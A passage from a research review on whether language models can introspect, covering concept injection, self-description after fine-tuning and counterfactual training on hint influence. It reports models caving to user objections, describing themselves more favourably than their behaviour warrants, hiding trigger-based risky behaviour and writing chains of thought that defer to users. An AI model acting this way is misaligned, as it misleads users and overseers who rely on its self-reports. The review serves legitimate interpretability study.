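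The term "content-agnostic" may be slightly too strong, because detection clearly depends on which concept the researchers inject. Gemma detected garlic in every trial and silk in none. But a detector can be more sensitive to some disturbances than others and still be unable to identify which one occurred.

Some evidence also suggests that information about the injected concept survives. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, who removed the injected vector before asking the question, gave Qwen2.5-Coder-32B a list of nine concepts and measured which one its activations favoured. Under the best of their 24 prompts, they recovered 1.66 of the $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits needed to pick perfectly among nine equally likely options. The model nearly always identified "programming", but never "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald reply that a trace of the injection could make one option more probable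 without the model recognising it as an injected thought. The list experiment can't distinguish between these accounts, because both predict better-than-chance performance.

### Other reasons for a "yes"

Lindsey's control questions had obvious answers, which may have hidden a general push towards "yes". *Introspection or entropy?*, a post on 14 open models, makes this objection using *logits*, the raw scores that a network converts into token probabilities. If $d$ is the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no", and the model chooses between only these two, then

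$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}$$

Suppose an injection raises $d$ by 4. On a question where the model starts at −2, the probability of "yes" goes from 12% to 88%. On a question about whether the Earth is flat, where it might start at −10, the same increase only takes the probability from 0.005% to 0.25%, which is too small a change to notice by counting answers.

The post therefore compares logits. Averaged over the 14 models, injections pushed the question about injected thoughts towards "yes" no more than they pushed factual questions (difference 0.013, 95% confidence interval −0.138 to 0.163). In individual models, the difference ranged from +4.14 for Qwen-1.7B to −2.83 for Qwen-32B. The proposed explanation is that an injection makes the model less sure of everything, which moves $d$ towards zero from either side.

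In another of the post's tests, models were asked about one concept after either that concept or a very different one was injected. A model that could read the injected content should answer "yes" more often when it matches the concept in the question. None of the 14 models showed a significant difference. This agrees with Lederman and Mahowald and is evidence against models reading the content, though they could still be detecting a disturbance.

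Growing uncertainty can't explain all of the results, though. If $d$ only moves towards zero, the probability of "yes" can approach 50% but not pass it, but Gemma claimed a detection in at least 90% of trials for 55 of the 500 concepts. When Lederman and Mahowald compared "yes" and "no" inside their two models on ordinary questions whose answer is "no", an injection made "yes" *less* likely relative to "no". An average over seven depths and five strengths may also hide an effect that appears only in some layers.

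Lederman and Mahowald found a bias towards "yes" that the usual controls miss. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report a thought injected into another model as one injected into itself. Even at a layer where it distinguished the two, it claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29% of trials and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16.3%. At all such layers, it still reported injected thoughts more often than it made any of these false claims. That is reasonable evidence of detection, but the false claims show how much the framing of the prompt can contribute to a raw detection rate.

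Singh and colleagues also point out that in Lindsey's design, the trials where someone changed the model's activations are exactly the trials where something is unusual, so a model could be detecting either one. They added a condition that changes only the prompt, for example by telling the model that it is obsessed with a concept and relates everything to it. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B broadly reproduced Lindsey's results on the original task, but both also often reported an injection when only the prompt had changed.

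That alone might be unfair, because "injected thought" was the closest answer available. Singh and colleagues therefore also offered the models three options: a manipulation of the text, a manipulation of the model's "thoughts", and neither. Llama performed near chance and favoured the "thoughts" option. Qwen mostly chose "neither". Gemma 3 27B, which did fairly well on the original task, failed this one as well.

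The models evidently can't tell where a disturbance comes from. In a test by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Coder did about as well when the prompt wrongly said that researchers had fine-tuned its weights. But a model that can't identify the source may still have access to its internal state. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a real monitor could represent the content of a state without recording its origin. In the original task, the text is the same with and without an injection, so information about the activations must still have reached the answer. Concept injection therefore avoids the flaw that Singh and colleagues found in the labelling tasks, where classifiers that read only the input did as well as the model.

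Shiller (2026) re-examined that year's results in *LLM Introspection*, published on 4 December. He repeated the existing experiments on a wide range of models and tested how much other explanations could account for. He also examined the relationship between accurate reports and models' tendency to deny having mental states. He calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can produce much of the appearance of introspection and generally weaken the case for it.

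Shiller thinks the question is still open. The models most likely to have the ability belong to companies that don't let outsiders inject anything into them, and he thinks it is now up to researchers with access to show that those models are different. Opus 4 and 4.1 were the best of the Claude models Lindsey tested, but they are well behind the current ones, so we don't know how a recent frontier model would perform under the stricter controls.

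### Signals that fade before the answer

A model may have detected the injection internally even when it answers that it noticed nothing. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues looked for such signals with the *logit lens*, which takes activations from an earlier layer and converts them into token scores using the network's final step. The scores roughly indicate which token the network favours at that layer.

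With a bare question, an injection raised the probability of Qwen2.5-Coder answering "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. Inside the network, signs of the injection appeared from about layer 48 of 64, well after the layers where the researchers had added the vector. These signs were strongest around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" could approach 100%, and dropped sharply in the last two or three layers.

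Lederman and Mahowald found a similar pattern when their models answered "no" after an injection. In the middle layers, the ratio of "yes" to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than in control trials, but late layers then suppressed it. This fits Macar and colleagues' finding that a default "no" can mask detection, although nobody has shown that the same gates operate in all these models.

A high logit lens score for "yes" in a middle layer isn't a report, and it may reflect something other than recognition of the injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that injections also shifted the output on confusing factual questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids. In some conditions, these shifts were larger than those on the question about injection.

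Prompts also changed the results in ways that are hard to explain. The document explaining how a model could detect an injection, which helped Qwen2.5-Coder so much, lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, where guessing gives 50%. The smaller Qwen was most accurate, at 84%, when meaningless filler text preceded a vague question about whether some concept seemed salient. If the document worked by teaching the model how to introspect, filler shouldn't have done as well. A simpler explanation is that prompts change how readily a signal in the middle layers reaches the output.

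### Which representations a model can report

Injection studies test whether an artificial disturbance shows up in a model's report. Another question is which of a model's ordinary representations it can report at all. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues addressed this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), part of Anthropic's work on the J-space. They developed a technique that finds the concepts a model is ready to put into words at any point in its processing, whether or not it goes on to do so.

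The researchers conclude that models maintain a privileged set of representations on top of a much larger amount of automatic processing. A model can report these representations, modulate them and use them in flexible reasoning. The technique also revealed reasoning and reactions that didn't appear in the model's output.

Gurnee and colleagues compare this to the difference between what people can and can't access in their own minds. People can say which ingredients they have thought of when planning a meal, but not how their visual system recognises a face. The comparison is about what information can be used for, and the researchers take no position on whether models have experiences. Their comparison resembles Ericsson and Simon's view that people can report the intermediate results they attend to, but not the processes that produce them.

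The finding is compatible with models being right about some parts of their processing and wrong about others. In the addition example, Haiku can report the answer, 95, but the estimate near 92 and the table of last digits might belong to the automatic part of its processing. That would explain why Haiku never mentions them, but it is a guess, and testing it would require applying the technique to the addition.

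A representation can also be reportable without the model reporting it as one of its own states. A representation of bread, for example, may be ready to produce the word "bread" in a recipe, a poem or an answer about injected thoughts, but only the last would be a claim about the model.

### From noticing a concept to describing a method

Of the injection experiments, one of Lindsey's comes closest to asking a model how it reached an answer. He gave a model a sentence and asked which word came to mind, but wrote the answer for it, such as "bread" after a sentence unrelated to food. He then asked whether it had meant to say that. Models usually called the word an accident. But when Lindsey injected a vector for "bread" while Opus 4.1 processed the original sentence, the model became more likely to accept the word as its own. Injecting the vector later, during the question about intent, did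 not have a similar effect.

The model must therefore have compared the word with activations from before the answer. This makes its report a grounded one about whether the earlier processing pointed towards that answer. Ordinary training can encourage such a check, because an estimate of how likely a token was, given the text before it, helps to predict the text after it. Lindsey also suggests that the check could help models to resist users who falsely attribute statements to them.

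The same replies also contained a reconstruction. After accepting "bread", Opus 4.1 explained why the word had come to mind by making up a connection to the sentence, when the true cause was a vector the researcher had added. The model had access to a sign that it had been inclined to say the word, but not to the cause of that inclination.

A similar gap appears when an injected concept influences a model's reply but the model doesn't report detecting it. After Macar and colleagues injected "irony", Gemma denied detecting anything, then remarked that it felt like a character in a "philosophical joke".

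To explain how it added 36 and 59, Haiku would have to report that it combined an estimate near 92 with a last digit of 5. If it could detect and name every active concept without error, it might list "about 92", "ends in 5" and "95", but a network that computed 95 first and then checked its size and last digit could produce the same list. The list leaves out the causal connections, which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues could establish for Haiku only by suppressing features and observing what changed.

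The detectors in these experiments are also poorly suited to reporting normal processing. Gemma's gates keep the model answering "no" until enough evidence of a disturbance builds up. A vector injected by a researcher is strong, out of place and present over many tokens. But an estimate near 92 belongs in the activations while a model adds 36 and 59, so even a perfect anomaly detector would flag nothing during the sum.

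Concept injection could still help test process explanations if researchers injected part of a calculation instead of an unrelated word. They could replace Haiku's last-digit features with those for a different digit, then ask how it had reached the resulting answer. To tell whether Haiku had access to the calculation and not just the answer, they would need a control in which it gives the same wrong answer with its last-digit features undisturbed. An introspective explanation would differ between the two cases, perhaps by mentioning the wrong digit only when the features had supplied it. If Haiku described carrying the 1 in both, its explanation would not depend on how it had calculated the answer.

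## Does fine-tuning on behaviour alone teach a model to describe that behaviour?

Concept injection changes a model's activations only while researchers keep adding the vector. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so its effect on behaviour lasts. If researchers fine-tune a model on examples of a behaviour and leave out any text that describes it, the loss doesn't depend on whether the model can describe the behaviour accurately, for the reason given in the two-network argument. In several experiments, models trained this way still described their behaviour fairly accurately.

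### Describing a learned tendency

In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on choices such as a 50% chance of a large reward or a smaller guaranteed one. The chosen answer was consistently the gamble, but no example labelled it as risky. In one test question that Lindsey gives, they then asked the model how it would describe its predisposition when deciding between two lotteries, and it answered "Risk-seeking".

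*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes two other settings from the same work. In one, researchers train a model on examples containing insecure code and later ask it how secure its code is. In the other, they train a model to play a game in which it has to get someone to say a certain word, such as "ring", without using the word or revealing its aim, and then ask which word it wants the user to say. The models answer in new conversations that contain no examples of the behaviour, so they can't infer the tendency by rereading their own replies.

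### Reporting the weights behind a choice

"Risk-seeking" is a coarse description, and a model that had to choose between "risk" and "safety" would be right half the time by guessing. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked for much more detail. They invented 100 agents, each of whom makes one kind of choice. Macbeth chooses between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The two options always differ on the same five attributes, and each attribute has a random weight $w_i$ between −100 and 100. The agent takes the option $o$ with the higher score:

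$$U(o) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\, o_i$$

Here $o_i$ is the option's value on attribute $i$, rescaled so that 0 is the lowest possible value and 1 the highest. The following choice uses invented figures:

| Attribute | Macbeth's weight | Condo A | Condo B | Adds to A's score | Adds to B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | −80 | 0.9 | 0.3 | −72 | −24 |
| Ceiling height | 30 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 15 | 24 |
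| Natural light | 40 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 28 | 16 |
| Quiet | −100 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −80 | −20 |
| Walkability | 20 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 12 | 10 |
| Total | | | | −97 | 6 |

In one training example, Macbeth chooses condo B, although it is smaller, darker and much noisier than the other condo. The example describes both condos and gives his choice, but it doesn't state how much weight he gives each attribute.

Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 such choices, 50 for each agent. They then had the models make new choices and used logistic regression to estimate the weights that best predicted those choices. The estimates correlated with the random weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the models had learned most of what they could from the examples.

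In separate conversations, the models saw two options and had to state how heavily they had weighted each attribute, without revealing which option they preferred. For Macbeth, a perfect report would be −80, 30, 40, −100 and 20. The reported weights, averaged over ten requests per agent, correlated with the estimated ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini.

Common sense can't explain this result, because the weights are random. A model that relied on ordinary tastes would report a large positive weight for quiet and get the sign wrong. Plunkett and colleagues checked this by asking the original models, before fine-tuning, for the same reports, which correlated with the fine-tuned models' weights at only 0.10 and −0.01. Singh and colleagues, who are sceptical about introspection in general, call this the most carefully controlled positive result in the literature. The fine-tuned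 models' reports are still far from exact, since a correlation of 0.54 means they account for about 29% of the variation in the weights.

### Practice at reporting

In the second experiment, Plunkett and colleagues also fine-tuned the same models to report the correct weights for 50 of the agents, tested them on the other 50, and then swapped the two halves. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. This is evidence that training on accurate reports can strengthen the link between choices and reports, but not that the link arises without such training.

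A third experiment tested whether the practice also helps with preferences the models already had. The researchers invented 100 more agents, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal, and did not fine-tune the models on these agents' choices. They estimated the models' weights from 100 choices per agent. After practice on the original agents, the correlation between reported and estimated weights rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

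The improvement therefore extends to weights that fine-tuning had not put there. But the first experiment used random weights, which common sense couldn't predict. Here, the models' idea of what Jean Valjean would like comes from common sense, so a common-sense guess about the weights could be fairly accurate too. Atkinson and colleagues, who took their task from this study, found that all but the smallest of their Qwen models reported such preferences better than chance before any fine-tuning. They suspect that common sense shaped both the choices and the reports.

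Practice could also teach a model to rely on the wrong cue. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, found that ordinary supervised training on self-reports led models to use signals that were only correlated with what they were reporting. Training on deliberately altered internal values produced more accurate reports.

### Access, stored knowledge or simulation

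Plunkett and colleagues say they did not test whether their models were introspecting. A model could get Macbeth's weights right in at least three ways.

The model might have access to its decision process. If so, it would use the same internal representation of the weights to choose a condo and to produce the report, and changing that representation would change both.

Alternatively, the updates that taught the model to choose condo B might also have stored a separate fact, such as "Macbeth dislikes quiet", which the model retrieves when asked. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM Introspection Need to Rule Out Causal Bypassing*, use the risk-seeking models to illustrate the difference. If such a model somehow stopped being risk-seeking but kept the stored fact, it would still describe itself as risk-seeking. They quote Betley and colleagues, who were unsure whether the description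 depends on the tendency or the same training data caused both.

Training the tendency away and asking the model again is not enough to test for introspection, because the further training could rewrite a stored self-description along with the behaviour. This could explain the result in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), where models that had become broadly harmful after narrow fine-tuning described themselves differently after further training made them behave better.

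In the third case, simulation, the model works out what it would choose and infers its answer from that choice. This could easily produce "risk-seeking", because the model only has to work out which lottery it would take. Simulation is a poor explanation for the weights, because one simulated choice can't show what a weight is. Macbeth would take condo B whether his weight for quiet were −100 or −60. The model would have to simulate many different choices before writing a number, or use the scores behind a single choice, which would amount to access.

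A model that writes out its reasoning has more opportunity to simulate its own behaviour before describing it. When Atkinson and colleagues let their 32B model reason before reporting, its reports stayed comparatively accurate throughout training, even early on, when the reports it gave without reasoning first were poor. They ran this test once and did not analyse what the model wrote.

The three interpretations are hardest to tell apart in the simplest experiment, from *Me, Myself, and π*. Qwen3-8B learned to use arbitrary first or second words in its replies, and could then say what those words would be. It could have done this by simulating the start of its reply. *Me, Myself, and π* favours association, in which the model learns to treat the answer to a prompt as the answer to a question about that prompt.

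Another test in the same paper is harder to explain as the model simulating its immediate answer. The researchers gave GPT-5.2 ethical dilemmas and asked it to predict, without writing out any reasoning, the probabilities it would assign to the two options after reasoning step by step. Its predictions were closer to its eventual probabilities than its immediate verdicts were. The model doesn't need to know about its own reasoning to do this, though, because asking it to predict a careful conclusion may simply make it answer more carefully.

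### What fine-tuning changes inside the model

Researchers have begun to distinguish between these readings by examining what fine-tuning adds to a network. They mostly use *adapters*, small sets of extra weights that they train while keeping the original weights fixed. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained an adapter on a single layer of Gemma 3 12B so that the model made risky or safe choices. They recorded what the adapter added to the activations, both on a training example and on an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all of these additions lay along one line.

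The adapter was therefore doing almost the same thing as concept injection. Wang and colleagues confirmed this by training a single fixed vector in place of the adapter, and the model then described its attitude to risk at least as accurately. Using the logit lens, they found that the vector from training on safe choices raised the scores of words such as "cautious" and "lowering". Fine-tuning seems to have activated a concept the model already had, which changed both its choices and its answers about itself.

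Bozoukov and colleagues obtained similar results for insecure code and the word game. They used the smallest possible adapter, which turns a layer's input $x$ into

$$\Delta W x = b\,(a \cdot x)$$

The vectors $a$ and $b$ are fixed after training, so the adapter can only push the activations along $b$, by an amount that depends on the input. With this adapter, 100% of answers about risk and 85% of those about code described the trained behaviour, compared with 100% and 82% for a much larger adapter. It did worse than the larger adapter in the word game, with 66% against 72% for "ring" and 56% against 68% for "spring".

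If one vector produces both the choices and the description, removing it removes both. This counts against the idea that the model stores a separate fact about its behaviour, because that fact would remain after the behaviour was gone. Lindsey also takes the result for risk as a sign that the description is partly introspective. But a vector for risk may make words about risk more likely, just as a vector for bread makes a model talk about bread. The vector would then affect the choices and the description separately, and the description wouldn't depend on how the model chooses. Researchers could test this by blocking the vector's effect on choices and checking whether the description remains.

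Bozoukov and colleagues also found that the vectors for risk and for insecure code were almost unrelated, and concluded that self-awareness has a separate representation in each domain. That conclusion doesn't follow, because each vector carries the behaviour the model learned. The vectors would differ even if a single mechanism turned every learned behaviour into a description.

Preferences are a better test than risk, because the preference weights of 100 characters can't all be reduced to one concept. Atkinson and colleagues removed their 32B model's adapter layer by layer, before and after its reports became accurate, to find out what had changed. In the accurate model, the preferences depended on layers about five or six places earlier in the network.

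Atkinson and colleagues then controlled where the network learned the preference, using Qwen3-14B. When they trained adapters on all 40 layers, the model chose well but reported its preferences inaccurately. When they trained adapters on only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, using the same kind of choices, the reports were markedly more accurate. Training only the later layers gave reports that were unrelated to the choices or negatively correlated with them. They propose that the parts of the network that put preferences into words can use only what earlier layers supply. Training on choices rewards a preference equally wherever the network stores it, so whether the model can also report it depends partly on chance.

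A further experiment tested whether choosing and reporting use the same weights. For each of the 32 model pairs described earlier, the researchers ranked the adapter's weight matrices by their importance for one task, switched on only the top few, and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the *other* task this restored. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices than the inaccurate ones to restore the same share.

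This is the best evidence so far against a separate self-description, at least for the accurate models. But it doesn't establish that they have access to the decision process. A person might use the same list of likes and dislikes to choose a condo and to describe their taste, and could do both without knowing how they get from the list to a choice. Similarly, a model that used one store of preferences for both its choices and its reports would give reports grounded in those preferences, since editing the store would change both. However, its reports would still be limited to what goes into the decision.

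The method also can't be used to certify an individual model, because the accurate and inaccurate groups have overlapping scores. Within one model, the overlap between choosing and reporting was only slightly greater for characters whose preferences the model reported more accurately (correlation 0.20, 95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.38). Atkinson and colleagues point out that an accurate model with little overlap between the two might be a "correct confabulator", which gets the right answer through a process unconnected to its choices.

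### Behaviours that models fail to describe

Wang and colleagues also trained Gemma to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Gemma learned this almost perfectly, but it did worse than the original model when asked about the trigger. This is a clear case of a model learning a behaviour without learning to describe it, although Betley and colleagues had better results on this task.

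The form of the question also matters. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models on many behaviours, such as introducing errors only when fixing spelling. They then asked general questions, such as whether the model had any unusual characteristics on certain types of prompts. Without extra training on self-description, the models named the behaviour less than 10% of the time at every size tested, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. A question such as "risk or safety?" is much easier because it specifies which aspect of the model's behaviour to describe.

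Models are also poor at describing the tendencies they acquired in ordinary training. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how often 12 models, including versions of GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, behaved in certain ways across nine evaluations. One evaluation recorded how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, broken down by academic subject. The models then predicted their own rates. When they were given only a description of the situation, their predictions correlated with their behaviour at just 0.04. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer in any subject.

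Showing the models the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but they did just as well when asked about "capable AI agents in general" (0.28). Other models' descriptions of themselves predicted a model's behaviour better (0.35) than its own description did. The models seem to have relied on a general theory of AI assistants and described themselves somewhat more favourably than that theory implied.

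These results are compatible with those of Betley and Plunkett. Fine-tuning on thousands of choices teaches a model a strong, consistent pattern that a single concept or a few weights can often summarise. A model's rate of giving in to users can't be summarised that way when it differs between law and chemistry. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a forward pass can represent what a model is about to do on one prompt, but that no single pass represents a rate across many prompts. In that case, a model could report the rate only if it had stored a statement of it.

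### From weights to steps

Training on behaviour can teach a model to describe some of its dispositions and preferences, though unreliably. In Gemma 4, for instance, Atkinson and colleagues found accurate reports only in some training runs of the 31B version, while other runs produced good choices but poor reports.

None of these experiments asked a model which steps it used to reach a choice. A network could choose Macbeth's condo by working out both totals, −97 and 6, and comparing them. It could also take the attributes one at a time and add up the weighted differences between A and B:

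$$-48 - 9 + 12 - 60 + 2 = -103$$

Both methods choose condo B, and they would agree on every other pair of condos. The report "−80, 30, 40, −100, 20" is true of both, so even a perfect correlation between reported and actual weights wouldn't show whether the model knew which method it had used. Human participants in the study by Morris and colleagues showed a similar gap, reporting their weights much more accurately than the shortcuts they had used to combine them.

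For the sum 36+59, the equivalent of a report about weights would be that the answer goes up by one when either number goes up by one. Haiku could report this correctly and still be wrong when it says it carried the 1.

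## Can models be trained to say what their answers depend on?

A model's statement about what its answer depends on is much easier to check than its claim to have carried the 1. Anyone who can run Haiku can change 36 to 37 and see whether the answer changes from 95 to 96. Researchers can run thousands of such checks and train a model on the results. A training target that records whether a model's output changed when its input was changed is called a *counterfactual label*.

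### From two runs to a label

Most of this work uses hints. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, took multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a large exam-style benchmark, and added a line such as "Hint: A". For one question, the label might come about as follows:

1. They run the model on the question with the hint, and it answers A.
2. They delete the hint and run the model again, and it answers B.
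3. The answers differ, so the label is that the response would change to B.
4. They show the model the question with the hint, ask how its answer would change if the hint were removed, and train it to reply with the label.

If the model had answered B both times, the correct label would have been that its response does not change. The training target therefore depends on how this particular model behaves, whereas an explanation of 36+59 in ordinary text describes carrying the 1 no matter which model is trained to predict it.

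A model that always gives the same explanation now has a high loss. Suppose that the hint changes half of a model's answers, and that the model gives a probability of 95% to "would not change" every time. If we count only whether the answer changes, its average loss is

$$-(0.5 \ln 0.95 + 0.5 \ln 0.05) \approx 1.52 \text{ nats}$$

A model that can tell the two cases apart and assigns 95% probability to the right label each time has a loss of only 0.05 nats.

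Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tried this with Qwen3-8B. The share of its explanations that were exactly right rose from 8.9% before training to 83.4% after. To be exactly right, an explanation had to correctly give both whether the answer would change without the hint and what it would then be. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) reports that counterfactual training also makes models better at saying whether they used external information supplied with a question.

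### Can another model learn the same thing?

High accuracy doesn't show that a model has access to anything inside itself, because it could learn from thousands of labels that it tends to follow hints on chemistry questions and ignore them on history questions. Another model, with no access to the first model's internals, could learn the same pattern from the same labels.

*Looking Inward* introduced the comparison that most researchers now use to separate these possibilities. Researchers train one model to predict its own behaviour (the self-trained model) and a second model to predict the first model's behaviour from the same examples (the cross-trained model). If the self-trained model's predictions rest only on those examples, the cross-trained model should do about as well, and perhaps better if it is more capable.

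The original tasks were simple. A model might continue "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji". The researchers asked it to name the second character of its continuation without writing the continuation first, and the right answer was "u". They trained models on about 30,000 examples and tested them on new kinds of prompts. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, the stronger model, predicted Llama's with 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4% accuracy, while Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. More data didn't close the gap. In a separate test that varied the amount of training data, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

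The researchers then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training included no questions about GPT-4o itself. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, GPT-4o's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%.

They suggest self-simulation as the mechanism, which fits the method's limits. Models did no better than guessing the most common answer when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of the main character in a story, presumably because a network can't work out a long text in a single forward pass. The training also didn't improve most other kinds of self-knowledge.

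The advantage disappeared when Llama had to predict whether it would change its answer if the user asked "Are you sure?". Llama scored 74.5%, and the cross-trained GPT-4o scored 76.5%. To simulate this, Llama would have to work out its first answer and then its reaction to the challenge. But Li and colleagues did find an advantage on hints. Qwen gave exactly the right explanation about itself 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for Llama-3.1-8B trained on the same labels about Qwen.

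### Labels that go out of date

Training a model to explain its behaviour can also change that behaviour. The training labels describe the model before training, and by the end it may follow hints more or less often than it did then. Blandfort and Pawar ran into this problem when they fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models learned to predict their behaviour, but the predictions could be about how they behaved before fine-tuning.

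Guo and colleagues reduced the drift by adding a second term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(M) = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_M(e \mid q)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{M_0}(y \mid x)\,\|\,p_M(y \mid x)\big)\big]$$

Here $M_0$ is the original model and $M$ is the model in training. The first term is the usual next-token loss for a label $e$, given a request $q$ for an explanation. The second, the *behavioural regulariser*, uses KL divergence to compare the two models' probabilities for an answer $y$ to an ordinary input $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the training examples. KL divergence is zero when the probabilities are the same and grows as they move apart. If the original model gives A 70% and B 30%, the divergence is 0.02 nats when the model in training gives them 60% and 40%, and 0.34 nats when it gives them 30% and 70%. $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second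 term, and was 1 in the main experiments.

The regulariser slows the drift but doesn't stop it, and the remaining drift can be used to test whether the trained model's explanations describe its current behaviour. Suppose the original model answered A with the hint and B without it, but the trained model answers B both times. A model that had only learned to imitate its labels would still report that the hint changes its answer, although it no longer does.

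On questions where the two explanations differed, Qwen3-8B usually gave the one that was true of its current behaviour, which Guo and colleagues call *introspective coupling*. The rate was 79% with hints. It was 82% when the model judged whether the writer of a Reddit post had behaved badly, where the cue was an instruction that presented the story as someone else's post. It was 63% for refusals, where the cue was a description of the user, such as someone helping at a children's homework programme.

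The trained model might have just become easier to explain. To check, the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen on labels from the trained model. The copy explained the trained model correctly 78.5% of the time, compared with about 88% for the trained model explaining itself. This check matters because explanations can also come to match behaviour when the behaviour becomes more ordinary. *Self-CTRL* (2026) reports that changing a model's behaviour to fit its stated rules raised a predictor's accuracy from 73.0% to 78.5% even when the predictor couldn't see the rules.

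Old labels can still teach a model to describe its current behaviour. The model can't look up the old label for a question it has never seen, but it can work out its own answers with and without the hint and report the difference. This gives the right label wherever its behaviour hasn't changed since the labels were made. During training with the regulariser, the model gave the same pair of answers as the original on about 86% of questions. Without the regulariser, this fell to about 54%, so reporting its own behaviour became a much worse way to predict the labels.

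### When the coupling disappears

Guo and colleagues propose a similar explanation, in which the labels have to stay close enough to the model's current behaviour throughout training. Several of their results support it:

- Without the regulariser, the explanations matched the original behaviour better than the current behaviour. The coupling appeared once $\lambda$ reached about 0.005.
- In one experiment, they remade the labels at every step so that a fixed share matched the model's current behaviour and the rest were wrong. The coupling appeared when at least 70% matched. At 60% or less, the explanations became inaccurate for both the current and the original model.

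Other results fit less well. Training small adapters (rank 80 or below) instead of all the weights produced no coupling, although behaviour drifted less. The coupling was also missing at the lowest learning rate, and it grew stronger at the highest rates, where behaviour drifted furthest. It remained when every label came from Llama-3.1-8B, whose labels agreed with Qwen's own on only 53% of questions, but the accuracy of Qwen's explanations of itself fell from 88% to 69%.

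The 70% threshold may not generalize either. The experiment that produced it used five times the usual learning rate, because wrong labels did little damage at the usual rate. Guo and colleagues say their account of when coupling emerges is incomplete.

They also looked for the coupling inside the network. They took two questions with the same hint, one where removing the hint changed the answer and one where it didn't. Then they copied activations from one to the other, one layer and token at a time, and measured how far each copy moved the output towards that of the other question. They did this while the model answered and again while it explained, which is possible because the request for an explanation contains the question. In the model trained with the regulariser, copies that strongly affected the answer also strongly affected the explanation, with a correlation of 0.89. The correlation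 was 0.527 in the model trained without the regulariser and about 0.20 in the original model.

This is fairly good evidence that training leads the explanation to use activations that also produce the answer. But a correct explanation depends on the model's answers both with and without the hint, and this result concerns only the answer with it. For the answer without the hint, the effects were about half as large, and the correlation appeared only when the researchers copied activations in one direction. That test was noisier because the two prompts no longer shared the tokens whose activations they copied.

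The coupling also extended to newly learned behaviour. Guo and colleagues trained Qwen to answer invented science questions, such as which label the "Lomar schema" assigns to a certain crystal, but trained it to explain its answers only on the real exam questions. It still correctly explained how a hint would affect its answers to the invented questions 90.5% of the time. A version that hadn't learned those answers did no better than chance. However, all of these questions had the same format, and each model learned to explain only one kind of cue.

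### Beyond hints

Training a model on hints may not teach it much about what else influences its answers. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) tested this by training models separately on hints and on broader questions. They trained the chain of thought instead of a later explanation. A second model, the simulator, uses the chain of thought to predict how the first model would answer a changed input. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its chain of thought until the simulator predicts correctly. Training then makes the rewritten version more probable and the original less so.

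For cues such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X", they scored the simulator on both kinds of mistake it can make:

$$\text{score} = \sqrt{\text{recall} \times (1 - \text{false-positive rate})}$$

Recall is the share of influenced answers that the simulator identifies. A model that always cited the cue would score zero, because every uninfluenced answer would be a false positive. Training raised the score by 35 points. On a set of logic problems, it raised recall from 12% to 87%, with false positives below 3%.

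The broader questions changed the original question's subject or inverted it, for example by replacing "most" with "least". On these, the simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, this gain came from the models' answers becoming more predictable, with no improvement in the chain of thought itself. Comparing this gain with the 35 points is a little unfair, because the scores are different and Hase and Potts kept only broader questions on which the simulator and the model disagreed. But they also found no transfer between the two settings. Training on cues that favoured an option didn't help much with cues against one either. The score rose from 34% to 72% for cues in favour, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against.

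One of their examples shows that training can change how a model reaches its answer as well as how it describes doing so. A woman asks whether she was wrong to eat her husband's last doughnut, and says she thinks she wasn't. After training, gpt-oss-120b first argued that she was wrong, then wrote that it would adjust its answer to match her view. This text comes before the answer and can influence it, so the admission may be accurate partly because the model now defers to the user in writing.

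### Labels from real conversations

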